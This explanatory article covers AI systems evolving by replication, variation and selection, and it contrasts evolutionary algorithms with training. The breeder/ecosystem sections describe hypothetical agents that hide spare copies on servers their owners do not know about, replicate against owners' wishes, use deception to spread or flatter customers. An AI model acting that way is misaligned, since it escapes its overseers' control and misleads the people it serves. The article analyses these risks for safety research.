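# Evolutionary AI: how replication, variation and selection apply to AI systems

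## What is evolutionary AI?

Evolutionary AI consists of AI systems that replicate with heritable variation under selection. Copies of a system differ from one another, pass their differences on to further copies, and become common or rare depending on how many copies they leave. A system need not be intelligent to meet this definition, but it must leave copies. In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, PNAS, April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI and robotics researcher Luc Steels call such systems "evolvable AI", or eAI. They argue that debates about AI safety have underrated the risks of these systems.

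Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. It can write an answer, a plan or a piece of software by repeating that step. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust during training and then store in a file. Anyone with access to the file can copy it.

An agent is a language model with the means to act. The paper *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* describes agents as language models combined with lasting memory, access to tools, and a loop that controls when and in what order the agent acts. The tools might be a web browser or a command line. Everything around the model, including its memory, tools, control loop and prompts (the written instructions it receives), makes up the scaffold. Thousands of agents with different scaffolds can use the same model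 weights. Editing one text file can be enough to change a scaffold, whereas changing the weights usually takes further training.

Replication means making another copy of a system, whether running or stored. A company replicates its customer-service agent when it starts a second instance for a busy afternoon, and a hobbyist replicates a model by downloading its weights. The system does not have to do the copying itself; a virus, for example, relies on its host's cells to copy it.

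Variation occurs when a copy of an agent differs from its parent, for example because someone added a line to its prompt or retrained its weights slightly, or because the agent rewrote its own code. Heredity means that the variant's own copies tend to keep the change. A line added to a stored prompt is heritable, but something the agent worked out during a session is not if its memory of the session is erased at shutdown, however useful it was.

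Selection occurs when variants leave different numbers of copies because of their traits. For example, agents with the added line might finish more jobs, leading customers to start more copies of those agents. A variant's fitness is the number of copies it is expected to leave, which is different from its quality. An agent that flatters customers into renewing their subscriptions may be fitter than one that gives them better advice. A variant and all its descendants form a lineage.

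### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists stated these requirements in general terms long before anyone applied them to AI agents. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ; different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' and offspring's contributions to future generations are correlated. The population will change as long as all three hold. Replication isn't listed separately because the second and third principles presuppose it.

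The list doesn't include genes either. The third principle requires only a correlation, which Lewontin pointed out could come from chromosomes, other parts of the cell or culture. Selection also doesn't require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

Evolution does not require life either. Lewontin's evidence was an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with raw material and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants took over. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore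 depends on its surroundings, and an AI agent that does well on one company's tests may do badly on another's.

Lewontin later reworded the third principle. The 1985 version, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, which is closer to the everyday sense of heredity. Parents can pass on their traits even when fitness doesn't correlate between generations. Lewontin had noted in 1970 that this can happen when a population reaches a stable balance and its mix of traits stops changing.

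In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety restated the conditions for evolution in AI as variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention requires only that each version resemble the one before. Hendrycks counts even a new model trained from scratch, so long as its developers reuse the design, data or training environments of successful predecessors. He uses web browsers as an example of evolution in this sense. Chrome added features, users moved to it, and rivals imitated it. If ordinary product competition counts as evolution, the statement that AI evolves is true but fairly uninformative until someone specifies what is doing the selecting.

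### Ten coding agents over two generations

In a hypothetical example of these conditions, a software firm runs ten coding agents with the same weights. Two of them, the testers, have an extra line in their prompt that tells them to test their code before handing it in, and the other eight are plain agents without that line. Every week the firm replaces all its agents with copies in proportion to how much of each agent's work customers accepted, making three copies of each tester and one of each plain agent.

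| | Plain agents | Testers | Total | Testers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| After one generation | 8 | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| After two generations | 8 | 18 | 26 | 69% |

No single agent got better at anything during those two weeks. The population did, because its composition changed. If *p* is the testers' share, *w*<sub>T</sub> and *w*<sub>P</sub> are the copies that each tester and each plain agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average over all agents, then the share changes in one generation by

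*p*(1 − *p*)(*w*<sub>T</sub> − *w*<sub>P</sub>) / *w̄*

In the first week that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 / 1.4, or about 0.23, which takes the testers from 20% to 43%.

Without variation, all ten agents might be testers, in which case *p* is 1 and the formula gives zero. The firm has 30 agents after one week and 90 after two, but they are all the same, so the population has grown without evolving. This can happen in real systems too. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and adds that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

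Without heredity, the testers' success doesn't increase their share of the agents. Suppose the firm wipes the prompt whenever it starts a new agent and gives the extra line to one new agent in five, chosen at random. Testers still get three copies each, so the first week again ends with 14 agents, but only about three of them are testers. A week later there are about 20 agents, of which four are testers. The share stays near 20% and would remain there for years.

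Selection disappears if the firm makes two copies of every agent regardless of its work. Eight and two become 16 and four, then 32 and eight, so the testers' share stays the same. If luck decided which agents got copied, that share would rise and fall, which biologists call drift, but it would not tend to grow.

If the firm starts no new agents, it can still switch off the plain ones and keep the two testers, which is a form of selection. But without replication the process ends there, because there are no descendants in which a second useful change could be added to the first. Some theorists would call even this evolution. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian change through its members' interactions with their environment, even if none of them reproduce. For AI, the ordinary,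 narrower sense that requires replication is more useful, because the worry is about changes that accumulate from copy to copy.

### From Butler to evolvable AI

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life" and suggested that machines might one day supplant humans. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a people who had destroyed most of their machines. Butler's account of machine evolution included variation and, in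 a sense, selection, but engineers did all the copying.

In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and others studied how a machine might build another like itself, and from the 1960s programmers used variation and selection to solve problems. In 2023, Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to present-day AI. He expected competition among companies and militaries to select for selfish AI systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals, though they agreed that AI that "goes feral" and reproduces without human supervision could be a grave danger.

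The PNAS paper followed in April 2026 and defines eAI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The only component that varied in the firm's ten agents was a line of the prompt, but tools, memories and weights could vary as well. A learning rule is the procedure a system uses to change itself based on experience, such as how an agent decides which lessons to write into its memory. When learning rules evolve, later generations differ in how they improve as well as in what they can do. Deployment conditions are the circumstances in which a system runs, such as whose computers it runs on, what permissions it has and how long it runs. A variant with access to a cloud-computing account can multiply in ways that an identical model without one cannot.

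AI also has forms of inheritance that animals lack. A copied agent can inherit everything its parent wrote into memory, whereas a weightlifter's children don't inherit their parent's muscles. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the paper's announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives this as one reason to expect fast evolution. Another is that AI systems could improve themselves by design, whereas organisms depend on random mutations.

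Many people use "evolutionary AI" in an older, different sense, to mean evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods. A programmer writes an objective function, a formula that scores possible solutions. The algorithm generates a batch of candidates, which *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy* describes as sets of numbers that encode solutions, and uses their scores to produce a better batch. When the search ends, the programmer keeps the best candidate, which may be a wing shape or a delivery route, and discards the rest.

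In an evolutionary algorithm, reproduction is a step in the programmer's code, and the candidates do nothing to bring it about. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Richards, 2026) instead starts with random 32-byte programs and provides no copying step. Programs that copied themselves still arose, through random mutations and encounters between pairs of programs. The two meanings of "evolutionary AI" overlap when engineers use an evolutionary algorithm to improve AI systems, because the candidates are then prompts or whole models.

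### Breeders and ecosystems

The firm with its ten agents is an example of what Müller and colleagues call a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. Methods that vary prompts or models and keep those that score best on a benchmark (a standard test) are also breeder scenarios.

In an ecosystem scenario, nobody controls reproduction, and fitness is whatever lets variants persist and spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their description of this fitness as "emergent, rather than human-determined". One of their examples is Tierra, a computer world whose programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry observes that Tierra is an ecosystem only in a limited sense, because its programs run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

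Both scenarios satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but much still separates them. If the firm's agents could spend some of their earnings on rented servers and start copies there without asking anyone, the instruction to test code would keep spreading for as long as it brought in money. An instruction to keep spare copies on servers the firm does not know about would also spread, even though it does nothing for any customer.

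The boundary between the two scenarios is disputed. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Müller and colleagues argue that when copying is this easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors do the choosing, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry disagrees, because thousands of farmers with different tastes produced the medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and he counts that as breeding. He seems right that human preferences still determine most of the selection among downloaded models. But breeders in the full sense also control reproduction, and a developer who has published weights cannot recall the copies, so open models fit neither description well.

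The PNAS paper also doubts that people who breed AI can stay in control of it. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which didn't affect whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and control depends on people having more of it. Boudry replies that chess computers now play far better than any grandmaster and have become no harder to control. The example is limited because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent may have a command line and a bank account. But it does show that an AI can become better at a task without developing a drive to escape.

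Most debate about extreme risk from AI has focused on a level of intelligence, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues regard AGI as an arbitrary threshold and suggest that a more critical one may be the level of complexity at which evolvable AI can evolve to become even more complex. Past that point, selection could add abilities that no developer had planned.

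They give two reasons why danger could come first. One is that organisms can harm and manipulate others without being clever. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The other is that AI systems use the same resources as people, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need, even without hostile intent.

The rabies example shows that something can do harm without intelligence, but it is poor evidence about how quickly harmful abilities could evolve in AI, because viruses evolved theirs over a very long history of selection in living hosts. Boudry raises the same objection to the paper's comparison with the COVID-19 coronavirus, whose lineage had evolved in wild animals for ages before it reached people. AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues could reply that inherited experience and deliberate redesign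 would speed up AI evolution, but by how much is an empirical question.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) describe the shift as one from asking how capable a model is to asking "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer still depends partly on capability. Müller and colleagues expect skill at deception to help AI systems gain the ability to replicate. An agent needs a lot of skill to find a server, pay for it and install itself there against the owner's wishes, but much less if people are glad to copy it.

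## How does it differ from training a fixed model?

A language model stays the same however many people use it, unless someone changes its weights. Its developers arrived at those weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers to reduce a stated measure of error. They then saved the result and began to copy it. The software firm's ten coding agents could all run on a fixed model like this, and their population would still evolve. Training and evolution are different processes, though one can take place inside the other.

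### Adjusting one set of weights

The loss is a single number that measures error, and it falls as the model's outputs get closer to the right ones. For a language model, it falls when the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in a text. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) defines the best model according to the training data as the one with the lowest average loss over the examples, among all those a given design allows.

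Gradient descent looks for that model by following the slope of the loss. For a single weight *w* and a loss *L*, each step applies the rule

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × d*L*/d*w*

The slope, d*L*/d*w*, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight rises. The rule lowers the weight if the slope is positive and raises it if the slope is negative. The learning rate *η* is a small positive number that the developer picks to control the step size.

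Suppose a taxi company charges €3 per kilometre and a model has to learn this from past rides. It predicts the fare as *w* times the distance, and *w* starts at 0. For a one-kilometre ride the loss is (*w* − 3)², so at the start the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes *w* to 0.6, the second to 1.08 and the third to 1.46. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after 20 steps *w* is 2.97.

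A neural network has thousands to billions of weights, and training computes a slope for each of them at every step. Each step also overwrites the previous weights, so once *w* is 0.6, the model has no record that it was ever 0. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) explains that, as a result, a network that learns a new task by gradient descent tends to lose the old one, even if it could have learned both together. The taxi model would also forget its old price if its owner retrained it in a city that charges €5, although it could never have learned both prices with only one weight.

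### The same problem with a population

An evolutionary algorithm can also find the taxi fare. The one below keeps four candidate values of *w*. In each generation it scores all four with the same loss and discards the two worst. It then copies each survivor once and changes the copy by a small random amount.

| Generation | Candidates (loss in brackets) | Survivors | Mutated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
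| Start | 0.0 (9.00), 0.8 (4.84), 1.5 (2.25), 5.0 (4.00) | 1.5 and 5.0 | 2.2 and 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 (2.25), 5.0 (4.00), 2.2 (0.64), 4.6 (2.56) | 2.2 and 1.5 | 2.7 and 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 (0.64), 1.5 (2.25), 2.7 (0.09), 1.2 (3.24) | 2.7 and 2.2 | |

The best candidate goes from 1.5 to 2.7 in two generations. It can't get worse, because survivors stay in the population unchanged. Many algorithms also use crossover, which *Self-Organisation of Evolving Agent Populations in Digital Ecosystems* (2012) describes as combining components from two individuals. Crossover doesn't apply here because each candidate is a single number.

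Gradient descent needs a slope, so the loss has to change smoothly with the weights. The evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, so it also works on things that have no slope, such as the line in the testers' prompt, which can't be added in tiny amounts. However, it wastes many attempts. The mutation from 1.5 to 1.2 went in the wrong direction, and only scoring it revealed this. With billions of weights, nearly all of a random change goes in useless directions, whereas gradient descent computes a useful direction for every weight at once. This is the main reason developers train language models by gradient descent.

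Gradient descent keeps only the current weights, while the population keeps several answers at once, including, for one generation, the poor guess of 5.0. If the company raised its price to €5 that week, that guess would become the best one.

Kruijssen proved a theorem about this advantage. Random mutations to a fully trained model increase its expected loss while the problem stays the same, but when the problem changes unpredictably, a swarm of mutated models can do better than any single model. In simulations with simple linear models, the mutated swarm contained the best model after about 80% of the changes. A single model can retrain after each change, but it makes errors until it has seen enough new examples. Language models are very different from linear models, so we can infer little from the 80% figure about how large the advantage would be for them.

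Despite these differences, mutation and gradient descent can lead a network along the same path. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied training that randomly mutates a network's weights and uses the loss to determine which mutations to keep. They proved that, in the limit of very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise, which averages out over many runs. The taxi example shows roughly why. At *w* = 0, a small increase lowers the loss and a small decrease raises it, so a procedure that mostly keeps improvements tends to increase *w*, as gradient descent does.

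### Evolving a solution and evolving an AI system

Whichever method the taxi company uses, it ends up with one number close to 3 in its app. The candidates replicate with variation under selection only during the evolutionary search. Downloading the finished app a million times makes identical copies, with no variation to select from. Using an evolutionary algorithm therefore does not by itself produce evolutionary AI.

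*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also describes a difference in timing. An evolutionary algorithm stops at set intervals to choose which candidates reproduce, whereas self-replicating programs have no such intervals. Programs that last longer tend to make more copies.

Approaches to a problem can vary and spread among AI agents while the agents stay the same. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said about 10,000 agents reached it in roughly 88 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this search to evolution because the agents tried many approaches, shared their findings and built on the promising ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents themselves change, because they modify their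 own code and the successful versions carry on to later generations.

Five questions separate these processes more reliably than the name of the algorithm does.

| | Gradient descent | Evolutionary algorithm | Evolutionary AI, breeder scenario | Evolutionary AI, ecosystem scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | One set of weights, from step to step | Candidate solutions | AI systems or their parts | AI systems or their parts |
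| Who or what proposes changes? | The update rule | Mutation and crossover | Chance, engineers or AI systems | Chance, AI systems or anyone who edits a copy |
| Who sets success? | The developer, through the loss | The programmer, through the objective function | The people who decide what to copy | Nobody |
| Does the system affect its own copying? | No | Only through its score | Mainly by meeting its breeders' criteria | Yes, by any means that works |
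| Does the process have an end? | When training stops | When the search stops | When people stop breeding | None that anyone planned |

The question about copying matters most for safety. A candidate fare can leave more copies only by having a lower loss, but an agent in an ecosystem scenario could also do so by hiding spare copies of itself.

Researchers determine what counts as success to varying degrees. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) contrasts "performance-driven" research, which optimises a predefined objective, with "complexity-driven" research, in which abilities emerge as adaptive systems interact with their environment. Researchers who take the second approach don't define a score, but they still influence what succeeds by the way they build the environment.

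The taxi problem has an end because no value of *w* is better than 3. Competing systems may never reach such a point, since an improvement in one changes the problem for the others.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Training a fixed model can reasonably be described as an evolutionary process too. Lewontin's conditions do not require random variation, and each step of gradient descent replaces a worse version of the model with a better one. Whitelam and colleagues showed that mutation and acceptance can produce the same result as gradient descent. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith also describes a very general category of processes in which successful variants become more common or are more likely to last.

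He then divides that category by how successful variants last. In biological evolution they last by reproducing, while in trial-and-error learning a central mechanism produces more like them. When a rat finds food by pressing a lever, something in its brain registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later.

Gradient descent is at least as centralised as the rat's learning, and it doesn't try out alternatives. The rule computes only one next value, so there were no alternatives to *w* = 0.6 to select from. In the formula for the testers' share of the population, *p* would be 1 throughout and the change due to selection would be zero. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues doesn't change this, because it is about how a network's weights move, not about networks that compete to leave copies.

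A broad enough definition of selection could still include gradient descent. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, a paper that examines culture with the Price equation (a general formula for evolutionary change), addresses the same problem. It observes that anyone can define "Darwinian" to fit a favourite case, so we should ask whether the label is useful. It is mostly not useful for gradient descent. Evolutionary theory leads us to expect traits that spread because they help their bearers multiply, whether or not they help anyone else. No value of the taxi weight can spread in this way, since the update rule responds only to the loss.

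Selection does happen around gradient descent, because developers try several designs and training runs and keep those that work. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the technology researcher Eric Drexler as saying that "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face survival pressures. That is a fair description of model development, but it fits less well after release, when customers decide which whole systems to run and which to drop.

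### Borderline cases

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of correct answers. A coding model might attempt a problem eight times and pass the tests twice. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like those two more likely. The attempts vary and some succeed, but the successful ones don't replicate. A central procedure changes a single set of weights, so reinforcement learning alone is not evolutionary AI.

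Training can also be part of an evolving system. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) simulates populations of cells, each with a small neural network whose layers are divided into two groups. In one version, mutation and crossover change both groups. In another, they change one group while reinforcement learning changes the other during the cell's life. In a third, reinforcement learning changes both groups, but the cells still reproduce, pass on their networks and undergo selection.

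Population-based training comes closer to evolutionary AI. Developers might train twenty copies of a network at once, each with its own learning rate and other settings. Periodically, the program replaces the weights and settings of the worst performers with those of the best, alters the copied settings slightly, and continues training. All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, and gradient descent trains each network between rounds of copying. Lo and Zhao connect the method with Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on what they have learned, as a successful network does when its trained weights are copied. It is a breeder scenario, but usually a short one that ends when the developers pick a network to use.

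Successive commercial releases are harder to classify. *The Selfish Machine* points out that GPT-4 did not make GPT-5 by competing in the wild and producing altered copies of itself. OpenAI's staff decided what to build. But the paper accepts, like Hendrycks, that market competition can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions.

Selection among rival models explains little of their design, because only a few companies sell leading models and each new version involves a lot of planned engineering. Selection among running instances can be much faster. When a large customer switches suppliers, thousands of instances of one model may shut down and thousands of another start up. But instances of the same model are identical unless someone customises them, so this selection produces almost nothing new until the next release.

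Agents that keep memories after training show most clearly how a fixed model can be part of something that evolves. A language model can adapt to the text in front of it without changing its weights, but Erden notes that this adaptation is temporary. A scaffold can make the adaptation last by saving the agent's notes to a file. A single agent with a growing file is only learning. But if the firm copies whichever agents have the most useful notes, the notes vary, pass to the copies and undergo selection while the weights stay the same. If the agents also generated and tested altered versions of themselves and decided how many to try, Lo and Zhao would call the process agent-directed evolution.

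This is a good reason to follow Rana and Singh, who want risk assessments to examine the agentic system around a model. A laboratory could test the weights every month, find no change, and miss all the changes in the notes.

### Darwinian spaces

In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith handles borderline cases by placing populations in an abstract space according to how strongly they show several relevant properties, rather than sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that populations in the most Darwinian region can evolve new and useful structures, while others change in only a marginally Darwinian way. Godfrey-Smith concentrates on three of the properties.

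Copying fidelity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, useful traits disappear faster than they can accumulate. Computers have the opposite problem because they copy files almost perfectly. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses multiply but have no source of variation.

Continuity is high when small changes in traits cause small changes in fitness. The taxi weight has high continuity because 2.7 is slightly better than 2.6. Computer code often has low continuity because one wrong character can stop a program from running. In a set of reviews also titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain that a population with very low continuity gets stuck because no series of small improvements leads to the best arrangement.

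The remaining property is how much an individual's success depends on its intrinsic traits. Burian (2010), reviewing *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gives the example of twins, one of whom is killed by lightning before having children while the other has many. If most reproductive success depends on chance in this way, the population drifts. The cells of the human body also score low, because a cell's long-term success depends mainly on whether it is in the line that produces eggs or sperm. Instances of a commercial model are similar, since the company shuts them down when demand falls, whatever their merits.

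O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture any of these properties. A landscape that is half flat and half jagged could have the same average continuity as one that is moderately smooth throughout, but populations would evolve differently on them. An agent's prompt is similarly uneven, since many changes of wording make no difference but deleting "not" can reverse an instruction. Godfrey-Smith responds to such problems by settling for rough scores, perhaps only high, intermediate and low, and treating the space as an aid to thinking.

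For AI, *The Selfish Machine* adds horizontal transfer and intelligent direction. Horizontal transfer gives a model "parents" in several lineages, as when a company borrows a technique from a competitor. Boudry and Friederich argue that this weakens natural selection. Their claim seems too strong, because bacteria often exchange genes horizontally and still evolve very effectively. If agents share a useful piece of code, the code can spread and undergo selection even though no agent has a clear line of descent.

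Intelligent direction is the more important addition. Engineers can predict some effects of a change before they make it, so designs can improve in large steps. They can also choose which results to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters more than where the variation comes from. For example, breeders can produce a gentle dog from random mutations by consistently choosing gentle parents. Müller and colleagues reply that people who breed complex AI can judge it only by its observable behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. So even breeders who fully control which systems reproduce may not fully know what those systems will do.

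Three AI cases might score roughly as follows. The last column covers hypothetical agents that rent servers and copy themselves without permission.

| | Population-based training | Commercial releases | Self-copying agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High | Intermediate | High |
| Continuity | Fairly high | Intermediate | Uneven |
| Dependence on intrinsic traits | High | Intermediate | Intermediate |
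| Horizontal transfer | Low | High | Possibly high |
| Direction by people | High | High | Low |

Population-based training copies weights exactly, makes small changes to settings and compares the networks on the same task. A new commercial model inherits designs and data but often relearns its weights, and its sales also depend on price and marketing. Self-copying agents could copy their files exactly, but their success would depend partly on luck, such as which servers were poorly secured.

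Judged only by Godfrey-Smith's three properties, population-based training would be the most Darwinian of these cases, though it is probably the easiest to stop because its developers can end the run. The three properties are therefore a guide to how well selection can build adaptations, but a poor guide to how dangerous the process is. How much people direct the process matters much more to the danger.

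Boudry and Friederich suggest that even AI outside human control might not evolve blindly, because intelligent agents could plan their own improvements. Planning would make the changes less random, but it would not necessarily give anyone control of the population. Companies also plan, yet Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition among companies can have results that none of them intended. An agent might plan every change to its copies, but which copies kept running would still depend on server prices, security measures and what other agents' copies were doing.

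## What do AI systems copy, change and pass on?

An animal inherits nearly all its traits through its DNA, but an AI agent inherits them through several components, and people can copy, edit or delete each one separately. If the software firm moved its ten coding agents to a newer model, the agents would get new weights but could keep their old prompts and notes. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters (small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves), tools, code and policies as things that could persist from one agent to the next.

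| Carrier | Copying | Sources of change | Persistence of traits | Who decides whether it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Download of a large file | Further training, rounding | Exact until someone alters the copy | The developer, or anyone once the file is public |
| Adapter | Download of a small file | Further training | Exact, but tied to one base model | Its maker and the people who attach it |
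| Merged model | Download of a large file | Averaging of several models | Each parent's traits may weaken | The person who merges, then users |
| Prompt | Copying of text | Edits by people or agents | Exact wording, but a new model may react differently | The agent's operator |
| Memory | Copying of a file or database | The agent's own notes | Good until entries go out of date | The operator, or the agent if it can share notes |
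| Skill library | Copying of small programs | New and repaired programs | High while the agent's tools stay the same | The operator, or agents that share skills |
| Scaffold code | Copying of code | Edits by engineers or agents | High, though one error can break it | Mostly engineers |
| Model-written training data | Reuse of text | Filtering, mixing with other text | Partial and hard to predict | Whoever picks the data, perhaps unknowingly |

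### Weights, adapters and merged models

Downloading a model copies every weight exactly. The copy changes when someone later fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) or quantises it (rounds the weights to save memory). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it starts from the other's weights, so using the same design or code is not enough.

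Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive, and adapters avoid most of the cost. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a study of how traits pass between models, give its formula:

*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is one of the base model's tables of weights. *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a table the same size as *W*<sub>0</sub>. If *B* is the column (1, 2) and *A* is the row (0.1, 0.2), the product has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B*, and *α* scales the adapter's effect.

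To train an adapter, a developer freezes *W*<sub>0</sub> and usually sets *B* to zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first. Gradient descent then adjusts only *A* and *B*, which the developer saves in a separate file. To attach the adapter, a user loads the base model and adds the scaled product of *B* and *A* to its weights; subtracting the product restores the base model. A rank-8 adapter for a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 64,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the table's 16 million weights.

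Merging combines two models without any further training. The developer takes two models of the same design, usually descendants of the same base, and averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. With three weights, it might look like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned for coding | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
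| Fine-tuned for French | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 2.2 | −1.3 | 0.5 |

The merged model has both changes at half strength. Behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights, so developers have to test how good the model is at coding and French. They can also make one parent count for more, or add both changes in full to get 2.4 and −1.6. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that every mainstream merging method is a weighted combination of this kind, or nearly so. Their tool uses this to identify a merged model's parents from a sample of its weights.

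### Prompts, memories and skills

Gradient descent overwrites old weights, but an agent can add a note or a program without changing the ones it already has. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent that writes code as it explores and stores the useful pieces in a lasting skill library. In *Prime Agent* (2026), some notes and skills belong to a single session, while others remain available to later sessions if someone explicitly requests it, so people partly control what later sessions inherit. The system also keeps old versions so that an operator can undo a change.

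In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent could build its own scaffold, which they call a harness. They had Google's Gemini models play two long role-playing video games, *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*. The agent started with screen images, a text map of the visible area, the game's buttons and a generic prompt. At regular intervals the same model, in a second role, reviewed recent play for failures such as walking in circles. It then edited the prompt, memory, skills and specialised helper agents, and the game continued from the same point.

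On *Emerald*, the strongest of three Gemini models reached all the milestones at a median cost of $130 when it could edit its own scaffold. With a minimal scaffold that it couldn't edit, it reached 98% of them for $215. The weakest model reached 20% with the minimal scaffold but only 3% to 13% when it edited its own, so an agent has to be fairly capable before its changes are worth passing on.

Some runs started with the scaffold from an earlier successful run. On *Red*, agents that inherited a scaffold and kept editing it needed fewer button presses to reach every milestone than agents that started from nothing. The benefit was less clear on *Emerald*. There, the strongest model's runs with an inherited scaffold cost $110 to $140 and reached 96% to 100% of the milestones. This is a very short breeder scenario, because the researchers decided which scaffold to pass on.

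Agents can also write down bad advice. In an earlier, human-supervised *Pokémon* run, an agent wrote a tool for choosing a destination from a menu and stored a note to trust the tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and got stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Any copy made during that time would have inherited the tool and the note. Good lessons can also disappear. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) points out that repeatedly improving a scaffold for the current task does not guarantee that it keeps earlier abilities.

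### Family trees on Hugging Face

Researchers can study real lineages on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there and traced descent through tags in which developers name the model they started from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

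The researchers measured resemblance by comparing the words in the models' metadata, which include each model's licence, languages and task, and gave more weight to rare words. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child, because siblings are separated by two rounds of changes instead of one. The siblings must have tended to change in the same direction, as when a parent supports ten languages and both of its children list only English.

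Many traits drifted in a consistent direction. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one, even where this may have violated the parent's terms. The stated task changed in 23% of pairs. Language support narrowed and moved towards English, and a child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

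The traits in this study come from the models' descriptions, not from their weights or behaviour. For example, a licence changes when a person enters a different one. About 30% of derived models had documentation with a phrase such as "automatically generated", and shared templates could make siblings look more alike than they are. The study therefore gives good evidence of branching descent and of consistent pressures on developers, but weak evidence about how the models' abilities evolve.

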